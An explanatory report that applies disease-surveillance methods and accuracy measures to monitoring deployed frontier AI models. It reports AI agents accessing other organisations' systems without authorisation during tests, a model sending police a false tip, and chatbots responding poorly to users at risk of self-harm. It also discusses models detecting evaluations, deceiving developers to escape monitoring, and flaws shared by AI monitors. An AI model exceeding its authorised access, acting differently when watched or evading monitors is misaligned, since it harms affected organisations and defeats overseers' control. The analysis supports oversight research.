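# Sentinel and Syndromic Surveillance for Deployed Frontier AI Models

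## What disease surveillance is and how it compares with watching AI models

Public health surveillance is the continuing collection and analysis of data on disease and injury in order to act on them. Health authorities use it to find outbreaks, follow the spread of known diseases and check whether a vaccine or campaign has worked. It is concerned with populations, and a single patient's record matters because many such records together show a pattern. Hall, Correa and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed the standard definition and kept it in *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance* (2012). They distinguish surveillance from research by its purpose. Using hospital records to control a health problem is surveillance, while using the same records to gain general knowledge is research. Purpose also determines how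 good the data must be. The textbook *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006) advises managers to accept somewhat less precise figures if they can get them sooner and more cheaply.

Several groups of researchers want to apply these methods to AI, particularly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is deployed once it is in real use by customers, the public or the developer's own staff. It can then be involved in incidents, which are events where an AI system causes harm or breaks a safety limit. Nobody has a full count of these incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that health agencies have long had to make decisions using data distorted by late reports, uneven testing and press attention. Epidemiologists have also acted before anyone understood the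 mechanism of a disease. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, gives the examples of John Snow, who traced disease to contaminated water without knowing the bacterium, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who linked smoking to lung cancer decades before biologists worked out how smoke causes it. Researchers often cannot explain why a large model produced a given output, so a method that starts from patterns of outcomes is appealing.

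### Five ways of finding an outbreak

Imagine a new influenza virus passes from poultry to workers at a processing plant in a rural American county. The first dozen patients have a fever and a cough, and most stay home.

Event-based surveillance is the scanning of news, social media and rumours for events that formal channels have not reported. The earliest trace of an outbreak might be a message in a local online group asking why half the night shift is off sick. *Event-based surveillance in the WHO African region*, a 2026 survey of 47 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), also includes reports from health workers who notice something odd in or around their clinic, and similar reports from members of the community. Most of this information is unstructured, and somebody has to check it. *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region* (Lowbridge, Chiew and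 colleagues, 2020) reports 2,396 events between July 2008 and June 2017, about 266 a year. Infectious diseases in people and animals made up 73% of them.

A few days later some of the workers get worse and go to the county's emergency department. No laboratory has tested anyone yet. Syndromic surveillance automatically monitors early, unconfirmed signs of disease for unusual rises. Here, a computer compares the number of patients with fever and cough to the usual number for the season. It could also track sales of cough medicine. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, which covers the 2025–26 season, reports that about 83% of US emergency departments send data to the national syndromic programme, often within 24 hours. This monitoring is fast but imprecise, since influenza, COVID-19 or something else may cause fever and cough. A fall in one disease can also hide a rise in another. *Disease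 Control Priorities in Developing Countries* gives the example of cholera spreading while diarrhoea from rotavirus declines, so that the total number of diarrhoea cases hardly changes.

Then a doctor sends a swab to the state laboratory, which finds an influenza A virus unlike the usual human strains. Human infection with such a virus has been a nationally notifiable condition in the United States since 2007, and the laboratory passes the result on. This is passive reporting, in which the authority waits for people who notice an event to report it, whether by duty or by choice. It covers a large area at little cost, but the authority has little control over the quality of the reports or how soon they arrive. It would have received no report if the doctor had sent the patient home with paracetamol instead of taking a swab.

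The result prompts active surveillance, in which the monitoring body itself searches records or contacts sources to find events. Epidemiologists call every clinic in the county, review the hospital's recent pneumonia admissions and test people who shared a shift with the patient. They find eleven more cases, two of them earlier than the one the laboratory reported. Active surveillance gives the most accurate and timely information, but it is expensive, so health departments cannot easily sustain it everywhere.

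By winter the virus has spread across the country, and nobody tries to count every patient. Health agencies instead use sentinel surveillance, which collects data closely and regularly from a small set of sites chosen to represent a larger population. Each week about 4,000 American outpatient providers tell CDC how many patients they saw and how many of them had an influenza-like illness (a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or a sore throat). CDC compares the share with a national baseline, which is 3.1% of visits for 2025–26. The baseline is the mean for weeks with little influenza over the three previous seasons, plus two standard deviations. Such a network tracks a large epidemic well, but it would probably have missed the dozen poultry workers, because a new infection can begin anywhere and the nearest participating clinic might be 200 kilometres away.

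A real outbreak might well come to light in a different order. The five forms of surveillance can also overlap, since their names refer to different things. "Passive" and "active" describe who initiates the reporting, "sentinel" describes where the data come from, "syndromic" describes what is counted, and "event-based" describes the kind of information the surveillance starts with. The network of 4,000 providers is sentinel surveillance because of how its sites are chosen, and it also fits the textbook's description of syndromic surveillance because it relies only on symptoms. Some authors divide the field differently. For example, *Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026) puts the routine notification of listed diseases under "indicator-based surveillance" and places the event-based and syndromic forms alongside it.

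The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a programme called Sentinel to study the safety of medicines already on the market. The name can mislead, because the programme does not watch a few chosen clinics, as sentinel surveillance does. The FDA describes it as active surveillance. The Sentinel Initiative's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel* explains that the programme sends a query to partner organisations, which together hold more than 540 million patient identifiers. Each partner searches its own records and returns the results without direct identifiers.

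### Why tests before release miss failures

One reason to monitor frontier models after release is that developers' pre-release tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million sessions. A developer who runs 10,000 test sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, while a hundred million sessions of ordinary use would contain about a hundred such failures. Repeating the same test does not rule out such failures either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that a model can respond differently to identical input.

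More testing would help with rare failures, but it helps less with failures that depend on circumstances the testers never thought of. Customers find new uses for a model, attackers look for ways round its safeguards, and companies connect it to software and data that did not exist when the developer tested it. The policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025) says that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after deployment, but it gives no figures. The weaker claim that some serious failures will appear only in use is hard to dispute and is enough to justify monitoring models after deployment.

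### Who holds which information after release

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) is an early paper that describes the roles involved in deploying an AI model. A developer builds the model, a host (often a cloud provider) runs it on servers, and a deployer puts it to use in a product or an organisation. One company may do all three, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Different companies may also share the roles. For example, Microsoft hosted Mistral's Mistral Large model on its servers, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. These examples are from 2024, but the division of roles still holds.

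The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found. If it also hosts the model, it has a record of what users typed and what the model did. A cloud provider that hosts someone else's model handles the same traffic and could count it by sector or region, though its customers expect confidentiality. The deployer knows what the model is used for, such as sorting job applications or answering patients' questions, and is likely to receive the complaints. Users see their own sessions and some of the consequences.

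A third party harmed through the use of an AI model may know only that they were harmed. For example, a pensioner who loses money to a fraudster using a cloned voice has no account with the AI company and no transcript (the stored record of a session, including the model's actions), and may not suspect that AI was involved. Governments have the information that companies volunteer, that a few reporting laws require, and that reaches the newspapers. Stein and colleagues therefore wanted governments to combine these sources, because a usage log or a report of harm alone is seldom enough to establish that the use led to the harm.

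A later paper, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), supports their account. It concludes that no single party can see every sign of harm, and cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sharing what each party knows is difficult because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully pass on without consent. Rao and colleagues also mention privacy promises to business customers as an obstacle.

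### How the terms correspond

Most of the working terms of disease surveillance have a counterpart in AI, with some slack in each pairing.

| Disease surveillance | AI models in use | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Case: a person who meets the written case definition | Incident: an event that meets written criteria | One model failure can harm thousands of people, and definitions disagree on whether near misses count |
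| Population at risk | Use, or exposure: the sessions, tasks or miles in which harm could have occurred | Outsiders rarely know how much use there is |
| Clinic, where a sick person first meets someone able to report | Deployer, who is often the first to hear of a problem | The deployer may be selling the product that did the harm |
| Laboratory confirmation | Transcript investigation | A transcript shows what the model did, but often not why |

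The second row matters most for reading any statistic about AI harm. Abraham and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together, and one can write their point as a product:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone reports

If a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, the model may have become twice as dangerous, people may have used it twice as much, or journalists may have taken twice the interest. Only a measure of exposure, meaning how much the model was used, can separate the first explanation from the second, and good measures are scarce. For self-driving cars, one study could use California's official records of autonomous miles driven. For deepfakes, it had to estimate use from the "stars", a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given to eight software projects on GitHub, with older stars counting for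 less. Stars measure interest among programmers, which is very different from the number of deepfakes made.

Case definitions cause as much trouble. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) asks analysts to define four things before they count: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts, and over what period. The paper applies this to conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts those in which a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A public database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some entries described one person and others a whole class of users, and the paper estimates that the twelve represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The increase is therefore sixfold or several thousandfold,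 depending on whether a case is a database entry or a conversation, and neither figure adjusts for growth in use.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference, which favours AI, is in how much detail the records can contain. The American sentinel network reported more than 124 million patient visits in the 2024–25 season, but CDC receives only numbers from it, not records of what happened during each visit. A developer that hosts its own model can have a nearly complete log of what the model did. Sidhu and colleagues describe the layered checks companies already use: automatic filters screen sessions as they happen, slower, more thorough programs examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs look for failures that both have missed. A developer that discovers a new kind of failure could also search old sessions for earlier examples, whereas an epidemiologist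 can do this only where somebody has kept records or specimens. Privacy and the number of alarms staff have time to check both limit such searches.

Only a few organisations hold these logs. Information about an epidemic is spread among thousands of doctors and laboratories, but Stanford HAI observes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI models perform after release, out of reach of policymakers and the public. A monitoring body would need to approach only a few organisations, but it would depend on developers to report on their own models. If one large developer did not report, smaller developers could not fill the gap, however many cooperated.

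Models also differ from viruses in how a problem spreads. An influenza virus takes weeks or months to cross a country, so a warning from the first town it reaches gives other towns time to prepare. A flaw in a model is present in every copy from the day of release, but it may stay hidden until a certain kind of request brings it out. A monitoring body should therefore probably spread its sentinel sites across kinds of use more than across places. A developer can also correct or withdraw a model on its own servers for everyone at once, whereas vaccines have to be given person by person.

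Unlike a virus, an AI model may react to being observed. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which according to Rao and colleagues raises the suspicion that they act differently in tests and in real use. Detection alone does not prove this, but the possibility makes data from ordinary use more useful for surveillance than data from staged sessions, and a sentinel site would lose much of its value if a model could recognise it. California's legal definition of a critical safety incident covers a related danger, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers also use AI models to judge the output of other AI models, because nobody can read millions of transcripts. Tempest-Walters regards this as the main point at which the analogy with epidemiology fails, because the measuring device and the thing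 it measures are the same kind of system and may share the same faults.

The discussion of complete logs so far assumes that somebody keeps them centrally. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Stein and colleagues noted that many such copies still run on rented cloud servers, where a host handles the usage data. Copies on private machines leave no central log, and the developer may not know that they exist. Much like a health department, a body monitoring these models depends on reports from deployers and injured people, a sample of sites that agree to take part, and rumours.

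## How to measure a surveillance system: sensitivity, timeliness and false alarms

CDC's *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (2001) is health agencies' standard checklist for judging a surveillance system. All nine of its attributes carry over to AI fairly easily.

| Attribute | Meaning in disease surveillance | Likely meaning for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How easy the system is to run | Length of the report form and number of bodies that handle it |
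| Flexibility | How cheaply staff can adapt it to a new disease or definition | Whether a new kind of failure needs new software or a new law |
| Data quality | Completeness and accuracy of the records | Whether reports give the model version, the dates and what the model did |
| Acceptability | Willingness of people and organisations to take part | Whether developers and deployers report, and allow searches |
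| Sensitivity | Share of cases, or of outbreaks, that the system detects | Share of incidents that the system detects |
| Positive predictive value | Share of reported cases that are real | Share of alarms that are real incidents |
| Representativeness | How well the data reflect who falls ill, where and when | Coverage of different models, languages and kinds of use |
| Timeliness | Speed of each step from onset to response | The same |
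| Stability | Whether the system keeps running and is there when needed | Whether it survives a software change or a lost grant |

Improving one attribute often worsens another. A longer form gives better data but fewer people fill it in, and checking every report before passing it on raises predictive value but reduces timeliness. CDC also points out that a system that catches only a small share of cases can still show a trend if that share stays about the same from year to year. This is encouraging for AI, where most incidents probably go unreported, but the condition is hard to meet because press interest in AI has changed from year to year.

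### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three measures of accuracy come from the same four counts.

| | Real incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| System raises no alarm | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP)

positive predictive value = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

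Specificity is the share of harmless records that the system does not flag. CDC's list omits it, presumably because a health department rarely knows how many healthy people went unreported. A developer that hosts its own model has a good idea of the equivalent number, since nearly all of the sessions in its logs are harmless.

Predictive value is the easiest of the three to measure, because staff investigate the alarms anyway and can count how many were real. Sensitivity is the hardest, because the false negatives are incidents that nobody found, and an evaluator needs a second source to estimate them. Where companies must record every self-driving car crash, for example, the evaluator can check press reports against the official records, but few kinds of AI harm have such records. A developer could also plant transcripts of known failures in its logs and count how many its monitor flags,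 though this only measures sensitivity to failures somebody has already thought of.

None of these measures can be calculated without a case definition. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no case so far of a model breaking out of its limits has clearly met that definition. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a broader term, "control incident", described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It covers any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A surveillance system that recorded no incidents in 2026 might therefore have perfect sensitivity under the Californian definition but very poor sensitivity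 under the federal one.

### Illustration: how a reporting chain loses incidents

As an example with invented figures, suppose AI models cause 1,000 incidents in a year, and an authority waits for people to report them. People notice half of the incidents and trace 40% of those to an AI system. In half of the traced cases, they know that an authority wants to hear about the incident, and they report 30% of those.

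0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03

Of the 1,000 incidents, 500 remain after the first step, 200 after the second and 100 after the third, and the authority receives reports of 30. The system's sensitivity is therefore 3%, although each step keeps at least 30% of the incidents that reach it.

A new law mainly affects the last two steps. If everyone who knew of the duty obeyed it, 100 reports would arrive instead of 30. If everyone knew of the duty and obeyed it, 200 would arrive. The other 800 incidents are lost at earlier steps, because nobody noticed them or nobody connected them with AI, and an authority can find them only by doing something other than waiting for reports.

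Tracing an event to AI can be hard even for professional investigators. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a line from the form, "I may have information regarding this case", which any member of the public might have written. The police had the tip for almost twelve weeks before Anthropic told them where it came from.

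The 30 reports are also unlikely to be typical of the 1,000 incidents. Organisations that keep good logs and have staff who read them will report a larger share of their incidents, so a careful deployer may appear to have a worse record than a careless one.

### Illustration: why most alarms about rare events are false

An automatic monitor avoids the reporting chain but can raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 transcript in 100,000 records a dangerous failure. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity checks 10 million transcripts.

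- There are 100 bad transcripts, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- There are 9,999,900 harmless transcripts, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 10,000.
- The positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 10,090, or about 0.9%.

More than 99 alarms in 100 are false, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of harmless transcripts. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the whole batch takes about 1,700 hours. The general formula, with p for the share of transcripts that are bad, is:

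positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

When p is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator, so better sensitivity hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 bad transcripts would still have a predictive value of only 1%. Better specificity helps much more, raising the predictive value to 8% at 99.99% specificity and to 47% at 99.999%.

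The cheaper remedy is to have a second monitor, with the same accuracy, check only the flagged transcripts. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, it would keep 81 of the 90 real failures and about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. Predictive value would rise to 89%, while overall sensitivity would fall to 81%. These figures depend on the mistakes being unrelated, and two monitors built on the same model may well flag the same harmless transcripts and miss the same bad ones.

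In 2026, Anthropic carried out a real two-stage search on a larger scale and for something much rarer: cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases, which the company disclosed on 30 July. In August, staff gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. All four were tests of hacking ability in which a configuration error had connected the model to the live internet.

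Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. If people had read everything the first stage flagged, they would have found one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts they read.

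It is harder to know what this search missed. It found all four known incidents, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The known incidents may also be easier to spot than the rest, since earlier searches had already found them. Given this result, those transcripts are unlikely to contain a large number of similar incidents, but they could contain a few.

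### Illustration: estimating the incidents that no list contains

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, with two lists of patients in place of two catches.

Suppose one organisation has a list of 60 AI incidents from a given year and another has a list of 40. Twelve incidents appear on both, so the first list contains 12 of the 40 incidents on the second, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents that year, then 60 is 30% of the total, and the total is 200.

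estimated total = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

Together, the two lists contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 are on neither list and the two organisations have a combined sensitivity of about 44%. The margin of error is wide because only 12 incidents are on both lists. A common correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 200 to 191, with a 95% range from roughly 120 to 265.

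The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not make an incident any more or less likely to be on the other. Public lists of AI incidents are not independent. As Mengesha and colleagues note, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports. Both will probably include a dramatic incident covered by a national newspaper, and both will miss a quiet failure in an office. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimate is too low. If the lists in the example had shared 24 incidents because they drew on the same newspapers, the formula would have given 100 instead of 200.

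Dependence can also make the estimate too high by shrinking the overlap between the lists. This happens if one list contains confidential reports from companies, the other contains press stories, and companies that report confidentially manage to keep out of the press.

The method also requires the analyst to recognise when two entries describe the same event, which can be difficult with AI incidents. When Anthropic published a set of unintended actions by its models in October, it left out the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). An outsider could not easily match those cases with complaints from the organisations. If an analyst missed three of the twelve matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267.

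Researchers with three or more lists can estimate some of the dependence between the lists and correct for it. Adding lists doesn't help them count incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list. If nobody noticed half of all incidents, as in the reporting chain above, capture-recapture estimates only the number of incidents that someone noticed.

### The 7-1-7 target

To measure timeliness, health agencies need to agree on which dates to record. In 2021, Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, and colleagues proposed a target called 7-1-7 in *The Lancet*. Under this target, a country should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within 1 day of detecting it, and complete the early response within 7 days of notification.

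For a disease that is new to an area, the date of emergence is the day the first patient falls ill. For one that is always present, it is the day cases rise above a level set in advance. The early response is complete only when officials have taken every action on a fixed list, which includes starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients and informing the public.

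In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Bochner and colleagues reconstructed the dates of 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to measure how often these countries met the target.

| Step | Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification | 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response | 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
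| All three | | 11 of 41 (27%) |

The countries did best on notification, although it has the shortest time limit. Finding the outbreak and organising the response took most of the time. The true figure for detection must be lower than 54%, because a study of past events cannot include outbreaks that nobody detected.

### Three AI events of 2026 against the clock

The same dates can be listed for AI events, with the developer taking the place of the clinic and the affected organisation that of the health authority. Three cases from 2026 received a lot of attention because people learned of them so late.

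*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a local television station's report that the false tip reached the police website on 18 July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) cites a police statement that the company notified the department on 7 October. Two days later, Anthropic published its report on unintended actions. The report covers both evaluations and internal use of Claude, and Hoefer says the tip was sent during testing.

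The second case concerns a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. This was therefore a test that touched live outside systems. The exact times come from government emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order:

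- The model entered the site at around 4 to 5am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. That was still 18 June in universal time, which may be why TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) has the prime minister giving the earlier date.
- OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August.
- At 2.42am on 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
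- Agency staff saw the email at 2.12pm on 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox.
- They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

In the third case, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They do not say when the break-ins happened or when the three companies learned of them.

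| Event | Was it a test? | Happened | Developer found it | Affected body told | Time to detect (target: 7 days) | Time to notify (target: 1 day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Claude) | Reportedly yes, on a live website | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 65 to 74 days | 7 to 16 days |
| Medicare statistics site (OpenAI model) | Yes, on a live website | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
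| Three companies' systems (Gemini) | Yes, on live systems | No date | No date | No date | Unknown | Unknown (public told after nearly two months) |

The ranges for Philadelphia are based on reading "late September" as the 21st to the 30th. Neither dated case came close to the target for detection or for notification. The delay in notification is more surprising, because health workers in the five-country study completed this step on time more often than any other, and a developer that has found an incident in its own logs only needs to work out whom to contact. Fischer and Presta report OpenAI's explanation that it waited to complete its internal investigation when it should have shared its preliminary findings.

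OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September was wrong about credentials (passwords or keys), even after four weeks of investigation. It said the company's review had found no evidence of the model accessing them. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's statement of 28 September, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early notices can be wrong, which is a reason to wait, but here the delay did not prevent the error. An earlier notice would at least have let the agency begin its own checks in August.

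The Australian government responded faster than OpenAI notified it, though not at every level. Work to strengthen the website was under way by 14 September, four days after OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only nine days after the email. The 7-1-7 standard expects a coordinated response within a week, so the government probably fell short as well. To give prompt notice, a company also needs a better place to send it than an inbox that staff check once a day.

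In both dated cases, the developer found the event by searching old records. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review started after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Without the July break-in, the Medicare case, which dates from June, might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The fourth incident in Anthropic's search took even longer to find, from January to August.

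Seven days may also be the wrong target for AI. It suits diseases because patients take time to fall ill and see a doctor, whereas a hosted model's actions are in the developer's logs almost at once. An agent can finish its work within hours, so an alarm on the sixth day would meet the target but come too late to stop anything. These cases came from tests and internal work, where detection ought to be easier than in a customer's business because the developer had the transcripts and was free to search them.

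Hoefer observes that the delay in the Philadelphia episode can be measured in at least three ways. The choice affects how prompt a developer appears. California's reporting deadline, for example, runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so the weeks before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach would not count against it. A monitoring body that recorded only the time from discovery to notification could give its best score to a developer that rarely looked for incidents.

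### Why counts need a denominator

Anthropic's search also shows how much an incident rate depends on the denominator. The search found three incidents in the first 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The first rate is about 2,500 times the second, although both describe nearly the same incidents. The first set contained hacking tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, while the second included a great many transcripts in which the model had no such opportunity.

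Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to define a subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT) before counting. These terms fit into one question: "among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject and opportunity together define exposure, and the risk event defines harm. The analyst then estimates how exposure and harm have each changed between two periods and compares the changes.

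| | Harm per unit of exposure is rising | Harm per unit of exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

An escalating problem needs urgent attention. Even when the rate of harm per use is falling, total harm may still rise every year, because use can grow faster than the rate falls.

The researchers' main example is the question about chatbots and self-harm from the previous section. The OECD's monitor was no more useful for answering it than the database mentioned there. Matching entries rose almost tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

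They therefore built an estimate from usage figures. OpenAI had published that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models responded well to such conversations. The researchers took those figures to mean that the models gave an undesired response in about 60% of cases until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They assumed that other companies' chatbots performed similarly to OpenAI's, and estimated that weekly American users of all such chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

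| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm: conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

(The paper inverts the last calculation, printing it as 3 ÷ 1.7, but its result is right.) Harmful conversations increased by about two thirds, while the chance that any one conversation went badly fell by nearly half. The paper therefore classes the problem as mitigating. Its statistical model, which allows for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, puts the probability of that classification at 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for no clear classification.

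The evidence for this verdict is weaker than the three rows suggest. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure mostly gives back that share, which comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models and was applied to every other chatbot. If the other chatbots improved more slowly, harm per conversation fell by less than estimated. The shares also come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging, so they may overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. That would inflate the 2.4 million and the 4 million, though not necessarily the trend.

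Annual totals also hide a reversal in the number of harmful conversations. The paper's own figures imply about 31,000 a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). On these assumptions, the weekly number rose with use until the summer of 2025 and then fell to slightly below its starting level, yet the annual totals show only a rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a single period, but a monitoring body with monthly data could.

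For many kinds of harm, even this rough arithmetic is impossible. The researchers grade their evidence in four descending tiers: direct measurement, combined partial sources, expert judgement and abstention. They abstain when the plausible range covers more than a factor of a hundred. Deliberate attacks are especially hard to measure because attackers do not disclose how often they try and nobody reports failed attempts. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using a broad population as the denominator, although the right denominator is the number of people the fraudsters targeted.

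## Passive reporting: who must report AI incidents and how much goes unreported

Health authorities learn of most notifiable diseases and drug side effects through passive reporting. The AI incident laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union rely on the same method, with developers filing the reports instead of doctors.

### From noticing an incident to answering the report

When a patient at an American clinic has had bloody diarrhoea for three days, the doctor has to notice that this is more than an upset stomach and send a sample to a laboratory. If the laboratory finds *Salmonella*, it or the doctor checks that the infection is on the state's list of notifiable diseases and files a report with the health department. Staff there remove duplicates, compare the case with the written definition and decide whether to ask the patient what they ate. The state usually passes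 the case on to CDC, but voluntarily, because only state law makes reporting compulsory.

The person who notices an AI incident might be an engineer reading an alert, a customer or the victim. A company lawyer will probably help decide whether the incident is reportable under a statute. In California, the report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers developers a confidential way to send it.

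California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the report form to ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form does not have to ask when the developer discovered the incident, although the reporting deadline is counted from that day. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

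### How much goes unreported in medicine

The share of disease cases reported to American health departments depends heavily on the disease. In a 2002 review in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose examined three decades of studies and found reporting rates from 9% to 99%. The average was 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases, and 49% for all other diseases. Many health departments have dedicated staff and budgets for the first group, which probably explains part of the gap.

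Reporting of drug side effects is much less complete. *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with a fuller count. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. At 82%, 100 reports would represent about 560 reactions, and at 98%, 5,000. An authority therefore cannot get the true number by multiplying its reports by a standard factor.

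Doctors in general practice failed to report a median of 80% of serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Reporting rates vary more widely for vaccines. Rosenthal and Chen estimated in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1995 that the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) received reports of about 70% of the polio cases caused by the oral vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Polio is rare and dramatic and has a known link to the vaccine, whereas few parents or doctors bother to report a rash.

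AI incidents probably follow a similar pattern. Somebody will report a model that breaks into a company, but if a model gives a wrong drug dose and a pharmacist corrects it, the error may never be reported to an authority. No study has measured the share of AI incidents that go unreported. The medical figures are only a rough guide, because a developer has better records than a family doctor but also more to lose by reporting.

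Automation can help with filing reports. In a 1999 *JAMA* study, Effler and colleagues compared reports that laboratories' computers in Hawaii sent automatically with reports that staff sent by hand. The automatic system produced 2.3 times as many reports for five diseases, and they arrived nearly four days earlier on average. A developer's monitoring software could likewise draft a report whenever staff confirm an incident. This would not help with incidents that nobody notices or that fall outside the legal definition.

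### An early warning and a burst of reports

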